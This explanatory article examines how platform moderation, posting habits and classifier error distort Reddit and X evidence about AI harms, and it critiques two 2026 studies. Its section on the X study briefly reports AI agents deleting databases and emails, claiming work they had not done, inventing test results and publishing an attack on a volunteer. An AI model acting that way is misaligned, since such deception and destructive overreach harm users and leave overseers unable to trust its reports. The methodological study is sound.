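# How platform moderation and migration bias social media evidence about AI harms

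## What can a social media post show about an AI harm?

People often post publicly about problems with chatbots, image generators and other artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A student might write that a chatbot invented half the references in an essay, or a father that a companion app told his daughter to skip meals. Researchers collect, sort and count these posts, as do some of the people who keep incident databases, which catalogue alleged AI harms mostly from news reports and submissions. Officials deciding what to regulate read the results. Many of the posts come from Reddit and X (formerly Twitter).

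Work in this area uses the word "harm" loosely. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated, so an allegation of harm is enough.

*TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019), a framework that adapts the error categories of survey research to online data, lists several advantages of social media posts as evidence, including larger samples, lower costs and near-immediate reactions to events that no questionnaire could anticipate. People who post also do not know that a researcher will read what they write, so they do not adjust it to please one. This advantage is only partial for AI harms, because a post about a bad conversation with a chatbot is still a self-report written for an audience. Researchers who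 count posts also have less control than survey researchers, who choose whom to ask and know how many refused. A count of posts covers only what people chose to write and what has not since disappeared.

### How Reddit and X work

Reddit, which opened in 2005, is a collection of forums called subreddits, each with its own topic, rules and moderators. *Reddit's new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (The Next Web, 2026) puts the number of subreddits above 100,000, and *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* (Rijo, 2026) reports 130.3 million daily users in the third quarter of 2026. Users mostly follow subreddits rather than each other, which *The anatomy of Reddit* (Medvedev, Lambiotte and Delvenne, 2018) treats as the main difference from networks such as Twitter. A complaint about a chatbot is therefore posted to a particular subreddit and seen mostly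 by that subreddit's readers.

Reddit readers vote posts up or down, and a post's score is roughly its upvotes minus its downvotes. Its position on the page depends on its score and age. *What Is Reddit?* gives the example of two posts that both have a score of 8, where the one from half an hour ago appears above the one from an hour ago. Most posts move down the page within a day or so.

Reddit's moderators are unpaid users, and its user agreement describes their position as "unofficial, voluntary". In its report to the state of California on the first half of 2024, Reddit stated that moderators take the majority of moderation actions in communities without the company's involvement. Reddit's employees enforce a sitewide content policy, with software that automatically removes posts that match a violation with high confidence. The company can also ban a whole subreddit. Below, "removal"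 means that a moderator, a bot or the platform took a post down, and "deletion" means that its author did.

Moderators of busy forums cannot read everything, so they rely on AutoModerator, a bot that Reddit provides and each team configures. Jhaver, Birman and colleagues worked as Reddit moderators for more than a year to study how teams use it, for *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation* (2019). A typical rule matches a word, phrase or pattern, then removes the post or holds it for a human to check. In August 2026 Reddit announced Rules Hub, a successor for part of this work, which uses a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) to judge whether a post breaks the intent of a rule. *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (Android Authority, 2026) reported that moderators can have it flag, hold or remove posts, and that Reddit does not yet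 consider it ready for larger or more complicated communities. AutoModerator will eventually lose its enforcement functions and keep the rest. Anyone who compares posts from 2025 with posts from 2027 may well be comparing posts that went through different filters.

X is built around accounts. A user follows other accounts and can read their posts in a timeline called Following. A second timeline, For You, mixes those posts with recommended ones from strangers, and X picks the recommendations partly by how popular a post is and how people in the reader's network have responded to it. In the code that X (2026) released in May, a model estimates the probability that a given reader will like a given post, reply to it, repost it, linger on it, block its author, report it and so on, fifteen actions in all. The post's score is a weighted sum:

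$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \, P(\text{action}_i)$$

Likes and reposts carry positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports carry negative ones. Engagement ranking orders posts by predicted or actual responses like these, and Reddit's votes are a simpler version of it. Unlike a Reddit post, a complaint on X belongs to no particular forum, so a researcher usually has to find it by searching for words.

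### Five claims that lean on the same post

Suppose a woman writes on Reddit that a chatbot recommended double the correct dose of a painkiller, that she took it, and that she spent the night in hospital. Her post could support any of five claims, which need very different additional evidence.

One authentic post can establish existence, the claim that harms of this kind happen at all. A post is authentic in this sense if a real person wrote it, the events took place, and the chatbot's answer was one of their causes. Screenshots are easy to fake, and people misremember what they asked, but a researcher can investigate all of this using evidence from that one case, such as the chat log or the hospital's discharge letter, without knowing anything about other cases. If nobody has posted about a harm, it may still be happening.

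Number is the claim about how many people have suffered the harm. The same AI system serves all its users and can fail them all in the same way, which Paeth and colleagues call multiplicity. They point out that when a system has millions of monthly users, even a small probability of a hallucination (a false statement that the model presents as fact) can affect thousands of people. The woman's post doesn't show whether one person was harmed or ten thousand.

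A rate is how common the harm is per use of the system. Estimating it requires a denominator, such as the number of uses or users. Five hundred overdoses would be one in twenty among 10,000 requests for dosing advice, but one in two million among a billion requests. The denominator should count the occasions on which the harm could have occurred, a figure that the systems' operators usually hold. The size of a platform's audience is public, but it is the wrong denominator. Reddit's 130.3 million daily visitors, for example, include people who never use a chatbot and exclude many who do.

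Trend is the claim that the harm is more frequent in one period than in an earlier one. People confuse two versions of this claim, that there are more cases and that there are more cases per use. When a product is growing fast, the number of cases can rise while the number per use falls. Mix is the claim that one kind of harm dominates the others, for instance that bad medical advice is a bigger problem than invented legal citations.

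The number, rate, trend and mix of AI harms all depend on cases that are missing from the collected posts. Following a harm from when it happens to when someone counts it helps show why these cases matter.

### From event to statistic

For a harm to appear in a study of social media posts, someone must notice it and post about it. The post must then stay up until the researcher collects the data and be somewhere the study covers, and the study's method must detect it.

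People fail to notice AI harms more often than one might think. A patient who takes a slightly wrong dose and feels fine never learns of the error. A job applicant may not know that software rejected the application. Someone whose delusion a chatbot encouraged may remember the conversation as the only helpful one they had.

To post about a harm, a person needs an account, some confidence and a reason. Shame discourages posting, as does expecting ridicule or removal by a moderator. Sen and colleagues observe that strict moderation leads some contributors to censor themselves, and that users who post nothing relevant for such reasons can't be distinguished in the data from people who never joined the platform. Publicity encourages posting, so after a news story about one case, people may write about things that happened to them months earlier.

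Survival depends on whether moderators or the platform remove the post, the author deletes it, or the entire forum closes. Coverage is the share of relevant posts made in places the study collects from. A study of four subreddits about chatbots will not contain the overdose post if the woman wrote it in a forum for people with back pain.

Detecting harm reports depends on the search terms, or on the program that sorts these reports from other posts. A search for "ChatGPT" misses posts that say "the bot" or "chat", and it returns posts that merely mention the product. Sen and colleagues stress that these two faults are unequal, because a researcher can discard irrelevant posts later but can recover missed ones only by collecting again.

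Putting the stages together gives the expected count, $E[C]$:

$$E[C] = U \times h \times p_{\text{notice}} \times p_{\text{post}} \times p_{\text{survive}} \times p_{\text{cover}} \times p_{\text{detect}}$$

$U$ is the number of uses and $h$ is the harm rate, the average number of harms per use, so $U \times h$ is the true number of harms. Each $p$ is the probability that a harm passes one stage given that it has passed all the earlier ones, so multiplying them does not require the stages to be independent. The formula leaves out hoaxes, jokes and mistaken accounts, which add to the count without any harm behind them. If one harm prompts several posts, $p_{\text{post}}$ becomes the average number of posts per noticed harm, which can exceed one.

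Engagement ranking acts through the other terms rather than having its own. For example, a widely seen post can lead readers to recognise their own experience as a harm, or a study can sample only the most popular posts.

### A count that triples at constant risk

Suppose a chatbot is used 10 million times in one period and 20 million times in the next, with one harm per 10,000 uses in both. Only two other things change between the periods. People become 1.5 times as willing to post, perhaps because the subject is in the news, and the share of posts that stay up rises from 80% to 90%, perhaps because a moderation team relaxes a filter.

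| Stage | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 10,000,000 | 20,000,000 |
| Harms (1 per 10,000 uses) | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Noticed (50%) | 500 | 1,000 |
| Posted (10%, then 15%) | 50 | 150 |
| Still up at collection (80%, then 90%) | 40 | 135 |
| In a place the study covers (50%) | 20 | 67.5 |
| Detected (75%) | 15 | 50.6 |

The count rises by a factor of 2 × 1.5 × 1.125, or about 3.4, although the number of harmed people has only doubled and the risk per use has not changed. The count per million uses still rises by a factor of about 1.7, because dividing by uses does not correct for the changes in posting and survival. These changes can also obscure a large improvement in safety. If the harm rate had fallen by 70% between the periods, the count would have stayed almost flat.

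Stages that stay constant don't affect the comparison. The study covers only half of the relevant posts, but it covers half in both periods, so the factor of 3.4 is unchanged. A trend can therefore be easier to establish than the number of harms, because a researcher only needs to know whether and how the combined probability of passing all the stages changed. Estimating the number requires the probability itself, which is 1.5% in the first period of the example, so each detected post represents about 67 harms.

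Estimating the mix of harms requires the combined probability to be the same for each kind of harm. Suppose an AI gives invented court citations to 1,000 lawyers and encourages delusions in 1,000 other users. If 80% of the lawyers notice, because opposing counsel checks the citations, and 8% of the other users do, and the remaining stages match the first period above, the study finds 24 posts about citations and two or three about delusions, even though the two harms were equally common.

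### Why it matters which cases are missing

A selection effect is a distortion that arises when the cases observed differ systematically from the cases that occurred. The overrepresentation of lawyers is one example, and it arose at the noticing stage. Missing cases alone don't cause this distortion. If every harm had the same 1.5% chance of being counted, the collection would be small, but its mix of harms would be roughly right.

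Survivorship bias is the selection effect that comes from studying only what still exists when the data are collected. It can distort trends over time as well as the mix of posts. If people publish a steady 100 posts about AI harms each month, and 2% of those still online disappear each month, a researcher who downloads two years of posts at once will find about 98 from the latest month and about 62 from the earliest. The number of posts will appear to have risen by nearly 60%, even though the posting rate never changed. Whole forums also disappear, along with all their posts.

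Statisticians sort missing data by what the missingness depends on. If a server fault deletes every fifth post regardless of its content, the data are missing completely at random, and the remaining posts are a fair sample. A weaker condition, confusingly named "missing at random", holds when the chance of being missing depends only on things the researcher can observe. Suppose two subreddits each receive 100 harm posts, and the strict one removes 40 while the lenient one removes 10, both without regard to which harm a post describes. The remaining 60 and 90 posts underrepresent the strict forum, but a researcher who knows both removal rates can divide 60 by 0.6 and 90 by 0.9 to recover 100 for each. The simplest statistical corrections use this idea.

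Data are missing not at random when, even after allowing for everything observed, the chance of being missing depends on the missing content itself. Suppose the strict forum's 40 removals are now mostly posts about self-harm, because its rules send such posts to a crisis line. Dividing the 60 surviving posts by 0.6 still gives the right total of 100, but it understates the share about self-harm because it assumes the removed posts resembled the surviving ones.

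The surviving posts alone cannot show which of these conditions holds, because the difference lies in the missing posts. Researchers also need copies captured before removal, the moderators' logs, or at least a close reading of the forum's rules. Removed posts are the easier part of the problem, since Reddit's data have often marked their text as "removed", which lets researchers count them. The platform's data contain no such record of harms that nobody noticed or wrote about.

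## Which findings about AI harms rest on Reddit and X?

Two studies searched millions of posts in 2026, one on X and the other on Reddit. The X study counted cases of one kind of AI misbehaviour and found almost five times as many in the last month as in the first. Its main claim is about change over time. The Reddit study sorted more than half a million posts into categories of AI harm. Its findings are mainly about the mix of harms, though some are also about change over time.

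### Counting AI scheming on X

In AI safety research, scheming means that an AI system covertly pursues goals its users or developers do not share. Most evidence of it came from laboratory tests, which critics consider contrived. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for it in ordinary use. They work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, and the AI Security Institute, a UK government body, funded the study.

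Their idea was that people who catch an AI system misbehaving often post a screenshot of it. They collected posts from X that met three conditions at once:

- the post mentions AI, by a general term or the name of a product or company;
- it contains a word associated with scheming, or a word or emoji that expresses alarm;
- it includes an image, or a link to a conversation that a chatbot user has chosen to share.

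The list of scheming words contains more than 1,000 variants of 175 base terms. Some are technical, such as "reward hacking", but many are as ordinary as "lie", "delete" and "problem", so the search was bound to return many irrelevant posts. The third condition narrows the results by requiring evidence that a reader can inspect, which excludes people who only describe what happened. For example, if a programmer writes that an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) wiped a folder and then denied it, the data will not include the post unless it has a picture. The listed search terms are also all in English.

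Between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026 the search returned 3,391,950 posts, which the researchers reduced in three steps.

| Step | What remained | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| Search on X | 3,391,950 posts | |
| A cheap language model discards clearly unrelated posts | 183,420 posts | 5.4% |
| A stronger model scores the evidence, and posts with 5 or more out of 9 stay | 895 posts | 0.5% |
| Researchers merge posts about the same event | 698 incidents | 78% |

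The researchers told the cheap model to keep a post when in doubt. They told the stronger one, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, to choose the lower score when torn between two and to treat doubtful cases as ordinary errors. A score of 5 means that the post shows clear evidence of behaviour that looks misaligned or covert, and that a mundane explanation is less plausible. To merge duplicates, the researchers grouped posts with similar wording, then posts about the same product doing the same kind of thing within 60 days. One story, about an agent that deleted a user's emails, accounted for 112 of the 895 posts.

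The term "scheming-related incident" covers more than scheming, because either misalignment or covertness is enough to qualify. An agent that openly ignores an instruction counts. The highest score, an 8, went to an agent that published a blog post attacking a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a widely used software library. In other cases agents deleted databases, reported work they had not done, or invented test results. The researchers found nothing catastrophic and judged most of the harm minor or easy to undo. They accept that poor comprehension could explain many of the worst cases as well as scheming could. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so raising the threshold by one point would have removed almost three quarters of them.

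The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first 32 days to 319 in the last 32, a factor of 4.9. More talk about AI could produce such a rise by itself, so Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared it with two baselines. Posts that passed the cheap model's screening rose from 31,159 to 53,449, a factor of 1.7, and posts that paired AI with a negative reaction rose by a factor of 1.3. The upward trend in incidents remained in a regression that controlled for the volume of both kinds of post.

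This comparison rules out one rival explanation, that people had become more willing to complain about AI. It does not rule out growth in use, the $U$ in the formula for the expected count. Agents that can act on a person's files and accounts spread quickly during these months. OpenClaw, an open-source framework for building them, came out in November 2025, and the large companies released several models suited to such work. Fivefold growth in the use of agents could explain the whole rise, yet it would barely show in a baseline of general talk about AI. The researchers had no denominator, and they list wider use, more capable models and changed reporting habits as possible causes alongside a greater tendency to scheme. Their significance tests show only that the rise was not due to chance.

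### The July count and its readers

The centre continued its count under the name Loss of Control Observatory. It recorded 158 incidents in June 2026 and 306 in July, according to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report. The Guardian received the findings, and other outlets also reported them. The News International's headline, *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026), is typical.

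The July increase looks less dramatic beside the earlier study. July's 306 incidents in 31 days come to 9.9 a day, while the 319 incidents in the 32 days to 12 March came to 10.0 a day. If the observatory searched and scored in the same way throughout, July brought the count back to its March level after a quiet June. DoNews' *英国AI失控事件激增* (2026) reported the record, an average of 11.3 a day over the 30 days to 7 August, which is about 13% above the March rate five months earlier. The headlines reported only that incidents had nearly doubled in a month, which is also a fair summary of the series.

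The number's origin became less clear as outlets repeated it. PhoneArena wrote that UK regulators were calling for emergency measures, but Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) attributes the call to the researchers, who want to require companies to report serious incidents and let governments temporarily restrict AI services. Eastern Eye also reported the observatory's cautions that most of its incidents caused no significant harm and that its figures probably understate the true scale because they depend on people posting on X.

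A Royal Australian Air Force learning page also cites the July figure and, because social media reporting is partial, puts the true scale higher. That inference is sound for the number of incidents, since most people who see an agent misbehave never post about it. The page also describes deception as becoming more severe, but partial reporting is not evidence of that trend.

### A map of complaints on Reddit

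In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) studied which AI harms people describe, without starting from a particular harm, and whether experts' lists leave any out. They did the research at Google, which makes some of the systems people complain about, and used Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite to sort the posts. The computing cost $3,515, which helps explain why studies of this kind are becoming common.

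The team began with 90 subreddits they knew contained discussions of AI harms. They labelled 124 posts from these by hand and used them to write a prompt that tells the model what counts as an AI harm post. They then ran the prompt on a sample from all active subreddits in May and June 2026 and kept the 1,000 subreddits with the highest proportion of such posts. Selecting subreddits this way can itself produce false trends. From the 1,000 subreddits they collected 5.7 million posts of at least 50 words, written between January 2025 and June 2026, and left out comments. The model flagged about 575,000 posts, or one in ten.

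Their definition of an AI harm is broad. It includes automated decisions, so a delivery app that assigns drivers to orders qualifies as AI. It also includes fear, so a post about something that has not happened counts if the writer is clearly anxious or distressed about it. A large part of the data therefore records how people feel about AI rather than actual incidents.

To build the map, the team had the model extract short concepts, such as "API token leaks", from a summary of each post. It then merged similar concepts until 43,000 were left, and arranged the 20,000 most common into 12 categories with 47 subcategories. Finally, the model assigned each post to every category that fit, so the figures below overlap.

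| Category | Posts | Largest subcategory |
|---|---|---|
| User frustration | 259,820 | Minor annoyances (99,458) |
| Hallucinations and inaccuracies | 94,005 | Failure to follow instructions (32,427) |
| Psychological distress | 82,024 | Anxiety about AI (40,959) |
| Technical glitches and outages | 80,345 | Bugs and crashes (37,746) |
| Platform governance | 77,704 | Wrongly blocked content (24,513) |
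| Privacy violations | 73,815 | Exposure of personal information (36,045) |
| Algorithmic bias and unfairness | 70,157 | Treatment of gig workers (34,023) |
| Financial harm and scams | 65,094 | Job loss (24,336) |
| Autonomous agents and devices | 50,670 | Faulty smart devices (23,241) |
| Misleading content | 45,170 | Deepfakes (14,929) |
| Cybersecurity | 14,181 | Attacks through prompts (3,493) |
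| Intellectual property | 9,157 | Imitation of artists (5,847) |

The post counts in this table depend on who notices a harm and posts about it, as well as on how often it occurs, so they don't reliably rank AI harms. In the category of bias and unfairness, 34,023 posts are about the treatment of gig workers and 5,380 are about biased hiring software. Delivery drivers see their pay every day and can compare it in their own subreddits, while rejected applicants often don't know that software was involved. The data can't separate this difference in noticing and posting from a difference in how often the harms occur. The same caution applies to the 99,458 posts about minor annoyances and the 5,393 about severe mental health crises and self-harm, because people in such a crisis may not be able to write about it and many forums restrict the subject.

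The map is more useful for finding harms that expert lists omit. Rowe and colleagues compared it with the AI Risk Repository of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), a taxonomy of 24 kinds of risk drawn from published research. Their own categories fully covered 13 of these, partly covered 8 and missed 3: concentration of power, environmental damage and the welfare of AI systems. Reddit users did write about these three subjects, but too rarely for each to form its own category. The posts also described grief over a discontinued AI companion and extra work for employees whose managers adopt AI too early, neither of which has a category in the MIT list. Missing posts matter little here because the point is only that these harms exist, not how common they are.

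Posts about AI harms increased over the 18 months, and Rowe and colleagues identified three subjects that grew faster than the rest. Worries about the privacy and security of agents rose sharply in early 2026. Complaints about exaggerated claims for AI, many of them from workplaces, made up a steadily larger share of posts. Posts mourning an AI companion came in bursts, the largest in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o for good.

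The bursts are the most convincing of the three. Their dates match events that anyone can check, and the posts appeared within days of those events. The membership and rules of a thousand subreddits do not usually change that fast, but slower changes could explain the gradual rises. Even the evidence for the bursts is narrow, since more than half of the 8,477 posts about lost companions came from three subreddits. If the moderators of those three had moved all such posts into the comments of a single thread, the count would have fallen by more than half even though just as many people were grieving.

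### How reliable are the programs that sort the posts?

Both studies used language models to decide which posts count and tested the models on a small sample that people had labelled. Their published figures allow two calculations that neither paper contains.

Rowe and colleagues report a recall of 0.97 (the share of real harm posts that the model finds) and a precision of 0.70 (the share of flagged posts that are real). Two researchers judged 50 posts that the model had flagged and 50 that it had not. The published scores imply that 35 of the flagged posts and 1 of the unflagged posts were really about AI harm, so the model found 35 of the 36 harm posts in this sample.

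In the full collection, however, the two groups are far from equal. The model flagged 574,761 posts and passed over 5,179,744. Each flagged post in the sample therefore stands for about 11,500 others, and each unflagged one for about 103,600. With these weights,

$$\text{recall} = \frac{35 \times 11{,}495}{35 \times 11{,}495 + 1 \times 103{,}595} \approx 0.80$$

On this estimate, the model missed roughly 100,000 harm posts, or one in five. The estimate is fragile because it depends on a single missed post among the 50 unflagged posts checked. If the researchers had found none, estimated recall would have been 1, and if they had found two, 0.66. The 95% confidence interval for the share of unflagged posts that were missed harm posts runs from 0.05% to 10.6%, which puts recall anywhere between 0.42 and 0.99 even if the precision is exactly right. Labelling more posts would take little work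 and narrow this range. If the team labelled 1,000 unflagged posts and found 20 missed ones, the interval for recall would shrink to between about 0.72 and 0.86.

The precision of 0.70 implies that about 172,000 of the 575,000 flagged posts are not about AI harm. Rowe and colleagues accepted this because they did not want to lose unusual complaints and expected the sorting into categories to filter out irrelevant posts. Only 21,629 posts ended up under "other", though, which suggests that most of the irrelevant ones are in the named categories.

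In the X study, irrelevant posts that slip through are the greater worry because the incidents are so rare. Shaffer Shane and colleagues tested their scoring on 52 posts, some of them clear examples of scheming and others with no evidence of it. Two experts scored each post. Their agreement with each other was 0.70, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Claude Opus 4.6's agreement with their joint verdict was 0.77, the highest of the nine models tested.

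That is a good result, but a test on 52 posts is too small to rule out an error rate that would matter here. The model scored 183,420 posts and gave 895 of them (0.49%) a 5 or more. If it wrongly gave a passing score to just 0.3% of all the posts it read, that would produce about 550 false hits, more than half of the total. Even if all 52 test posts had been irrelevant and the model had rejected every one, the true error rate could still be as high as 5.6% at 95% confidence. To show that it is below 0.3%, the researchers would need about 1,000 irrelevant posts and no mistakes. A simpler check would be for people to read a random sample of the 895 hits and report how many deserved their score. The researchers did read individual incidents, but they concentrated on those with high scores.

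False hits affect the 4.9-fold growth less than they affect the total. If the model makes errors at a constant rate, false hits grow only as fast as the posts it reads, which is 1.7 times. For example, if 0.1% of those posts are false hits, each counted as a separate incident, about 31 of the first month's 65 incidents and 53 of the last month's 319 would be false. Genuine incidents would then rise from 34 to 266, or nearly eightfold, so the errors would make the growth look smaller than it was. A constant error rate could not have been much above 0.2%, because the first month had only 65 incidents from 31,159 posts. Over the five months, that rate would explain at most about 380 of the 895 hits.

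False positives could explain the growth only if they became more common, and a rise in their rate from 0.2% to 0.6% would account for all of it. The same model scored every post under the same instructions, so the posts themselves would have had to change. That could happen as more people use agents and post screenshots of them botching tasks, which can look a lot like disobedience. Shaffer Shane and colleagues consider distinguishing scheming from malfunction perhaps the most fundamental difficulty in interpreting their data.

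### Who writes the posts

Technology professionals and AI enthusiasts are overrepresented on X, and Eastern Eye reported that software developers posted most of the observatory's cases in 2026. This partly explains why so many incidents involve code, files and databases. Shaffer Shane and colleagues expect their method to underrepresent ordinary chatbot use and AI in healthcare, education and government.

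Confidentiality reduces reports from the people otherwise best placed to make them. The study's search requires a screenshot or a link, but a developer at a bank or a hospital who sees an agent delete records may not be allowed to share the transcript. Developers can often describe such an event without identifying their employer, but publishing a screenshot of the employer's systems is much harder. The missing reports are therefore likely to come from workplaces where an agent can do more damage than on a hobbyist's laptop. The number of missing reports can't be estimated from the study.

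Reddit's users are younger, better educated, and more often male and American than the general population. Rowe and colleagues infer that their map underrepresents harms to older adults, women, people who do not speak English and marginalised communities. They take the user profile from other research on the platform, since Reddit posts do not include the author's age or sex. This also makes the bias hard to correct, because researchers cannot identify older women's posts, for example, to give them more weight.

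Who posts also affects which harms appear in the data. The author is the person harmed in more than 70% of the posts. Harm to people who do not use Reddit appears only if someone else writes about it. Voice-cloning scams against pensioners, for example, enter the data mostly through posts by their children and grandchildren. The gravest harms depend most on reports from other people, because those who die or lose the capacity to write cannot post.

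### Faked and machine-written posts

Shaffer Shane and colleagues list four ways a post can mislead: the transcript is fake, the user's account of it is false or exaggerated, the behaviour is an ordinary error, or it took place in an experiment. Their main defence is the scoring prompt, in which they instruct the model to give a zero to jokes, memes, advertising and conversations where the user deliberately provoked the behaviour, and a low score to posts with unclear context. Links to shared conversations offer better protection, because the chatbot's own website displays the exchange and users cannot doctor it. The researchers also looked into the background of some incidents.

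Still, the model usually scored a post's authenticity from the post alone. The scoring rules favor complete, detailed transcripts over partial ones, so a careful forger could score higher than an honest user with a badly cropped image. The researchers acknowledge that some reports may be inauthentic and suggest contacting the people who posted them when a use requires more certainty.

As one safeguard, the prompt excludes or marks down posts whose authors seem paranoid or are deep in a role-play about an AI becoming conscious. This makes sense for counting scheming, because such posts are poor evidence of what a system did. But people whom a chatbot has drawn into delusions often write this way, so anyone who reused the data to study mental health harms would miss many of the victims.

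Rowe and colleagues did not check whether the events described in the posts happened. They call the posts partial and noisy traces of harm and intend the map as a guide to what deserves closer study. They checked the model's summaries against the posts and found 93% of them factual, meaning the summaries matched what the posters wrote, whether or not it was true. They mention that social media contains a growing amount of AI-generated text, but their method includes no step to detect it.

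Two well-known cases show the risk of deception on Reddit. In January 2026 a user who claimed to be a developer at a food delivery company wrote that its software exploited drivers according to how desperate they were for work. The post drew tens of thousands of upvotes. When the journalist Casey Newton asked for proof, the user sent a photograph of a staff badge, which turned out to be AI-generated. A post like this would fit into the largest subcategory of bias and unfairness on the Reddit map. In the other case, researchers from the University of Zurich used AI to write more than a thousand comments on r/changemyview, a debating forum, some in the voice of invented people such as a trauma counsellor. The forum's moderators learned of it when the researchers told them in 2025.

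A single hoax hardly affects a count of 34,000 posts. It matters much more to a claim that a type of harm exists, which may rest on one or two striking cases. A hoax can also prompt readers to post genuine experiences of their own. Large numbers of machine-written posts could inflate a whole category, and neither study can measure how many there are.

### Databases that start from the news

Older incident databases mostly don't collect social media posts. The AI Incident Database, run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, holds more than 1,600 cases. Its editors choose them from submissions that draw on news, industry and academic sources. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses language models to find cases in news reports worldwide and lists more than 17,000. MIT's AI Incident Tracker only classifies cases from the AI Incident Database, using a language model, so the two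 have the same gaps, and agreement between them is not evidence that either is complete.

The AI Incident Database grows far more slowly than the observatory's count of incidents on X. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports that the database added 148 incidents of all kinds from May to July 2026. The observatory recorded 464 incidents of one kind on X in June and July alone. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found only a small fraction of their incidents in the database. They attribute this to news coverage favoring novelty, emotion, human subjects, and serious, measurable harm. An agent deleting a programmer's folder has few of these qualities. News reports also take time, and a case can need days, weeks or months to reach a database.

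The two kinds of source therefore miss nearly opposite kinds of cases. A death that leads to a lawsuit will probably reach the news but may never appear on X as a screenshot, while a coding agent that lies about its work will appear on X, if anywhere. Editors who read each case also check the claim against other sources, which neither study of posts did at scale. But the mix of harms in the database follows journalists' interests, much as the mix on Reddit follows its users' interests.

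The sources also draw on each other. In August 2026 the OECD monitor logged press coverage of the observatory's July figure as a separate incident, titled *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). The entry's AI-generated summary refers to more than 300 incidents in July, a count the observatory had based on posts on X. Treating the monitor and the observatory as independent evidence of a surge in July would therefore count the same posts twice.

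## What do moderators remove, and how does that change the picture of AI harms?

A Reddit post's chance of staying up until someone collects it ($p_{\text{survive}}$ in the formula for the expected count) depends on Reddit's software and staff, AutoModerator, the volunteer moderators and the post's author. These act at very different speeds.

The speed of removal matters because researchers often get old Reddit posts from archives that copy them as they appear. Guo and Caine (2025), in *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit*, explain that one such archive, Pushshift, stored posts in real time unless a moderation bot had already removed them. An archive may therefore still hold the text of a post that a human moderator took down the next day, but hardly anyone except the moderators ever sees a post that AutoModerator removes on arrival.

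### From submission to deletion

| What takes the post down | How fast | What a visitor finds |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit's automatic filters | Can be immediate | A notice that Reddit removed it |
| AutoModerator and other bots | Usually on submission | The word "removed" |
| Volunteer moderators | Mostly within three days, for comments | The word "removed" |
| Reddit's staff | After a review | A notice that Reddit removed it |
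| The author | At any time | The word "deleted" |

Li, Hecht and Chancellor (2022) explain in *All That's Happening behind the Scenes* that a removed post disappears from the subreddit's front page but keeps its web address, where the word "removed" replaces the text. Posts that users delete themselves are labeled differently, so researchers can tell moderation from self-deletion, but the labels don't restore the missing text.

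Ye, Sikka and colleagues (2023) tracked 1.8 million comments in 56 subreddits for *Multilingual Content Moderation*, which has the best figures on how quickly human moderators act. Moderators made most of their removals within three days and about 93% within seven. Posts that are at least a week old when researchers collect them have therefore been through nearly all the moderation they will get. But users can delete their own posts at any time. For example, someone who wrote about falling in love with a chatbot may delete the post two years later, when a new partner finds the account.

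Company policy also affects what volunteer moderators remove. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) quotes a bot's notice that one subreddit was filtering all comments by default because of the aggressiveness of "Anti-Evil Operations", the account through which Reddit's staff moderate. In extreme cases the staff close a subreddit or replace its moderators, so volunteers have a motive to remove borderline posts before the company notices them. A researcher would see an unusually strict forum and might never learn that pressure from Reddit was the cause.

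### How much comes down

Li and colleagues obtained private moderation logs from 126 subreddits. Bots took 73% of the roughly 25,800 actions a day and did different kinds of work from human moderators.

| Actions per day, 126 subreddits | Bots | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 2,714 | 821 |
| Comments removed | 4,508 | 1,477 |
| Posts approved | 175 | 1,159 |
| Comments approved | 43 | 1,017 |

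Bots made about three quarters of the removals, while humans made most of the approvals, some of which restored what a bot had taken down.

The paper does not give the share of posts that disappear, but these figures allow a rough estimate. The subreddits averaged a little over 70 posts a day each, or about 9,000 in all, so 3,535 daily removals come to at most 40% of posts. If every human approval restored a removed post, the share falls to about 27%. It would be lower still if the post counts left out posts that AutoModerator removed on arrival. The same calculation for comments gives at most 7%. Moderation therefore seems to remove a much larger share of posts than of comments, which is a drawback for studies like that of Rowe and colleagues, who collected only posts.

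Ye and colleagues found a far lower removal rate for comments, 1.84%, but they collected comments from a live stream, which would have missed many that AutoModerator removed on arrival. The variation between subreddits matters more than the average, since the rate ranged from 0% in some to 21.7% in the strictest. If two forums receive equal numbers of harm reports and remove them at those two rates, the lenient forum will appear to have 28% more.

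Ye and colleagues labelled about 1,200 Reddit comments by hand and judged 72% of the removed ones inoffensive, compared with 80% of those that stayed up. Many of the inoffensive comments that moderators removed criticised the subreddit or disagreed with its aims. In r/halo, a forum for fans of the video game series, moderators removed a comment expressing disappointment with a Halo games console, and the researchers suspect they did so because it criticised the product. This is only one comment, and the motive is a guess, but many forums about AI are also fan forums, and reports of harm usually criticise the product, so moderators there may remove them for the same reason.

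All of these logs come from moderators who agreed to share them. Li and colleagues studied 84 subreddits that already published their logs through a bot called publicmodlogs, many of which strongly opposed censorship. The team also invited 400 other subreddits at random, and 42 took part. None of these studies reports a removal rate for forums about AI, so the share of AI harm posts that moderators remove is still unknown.

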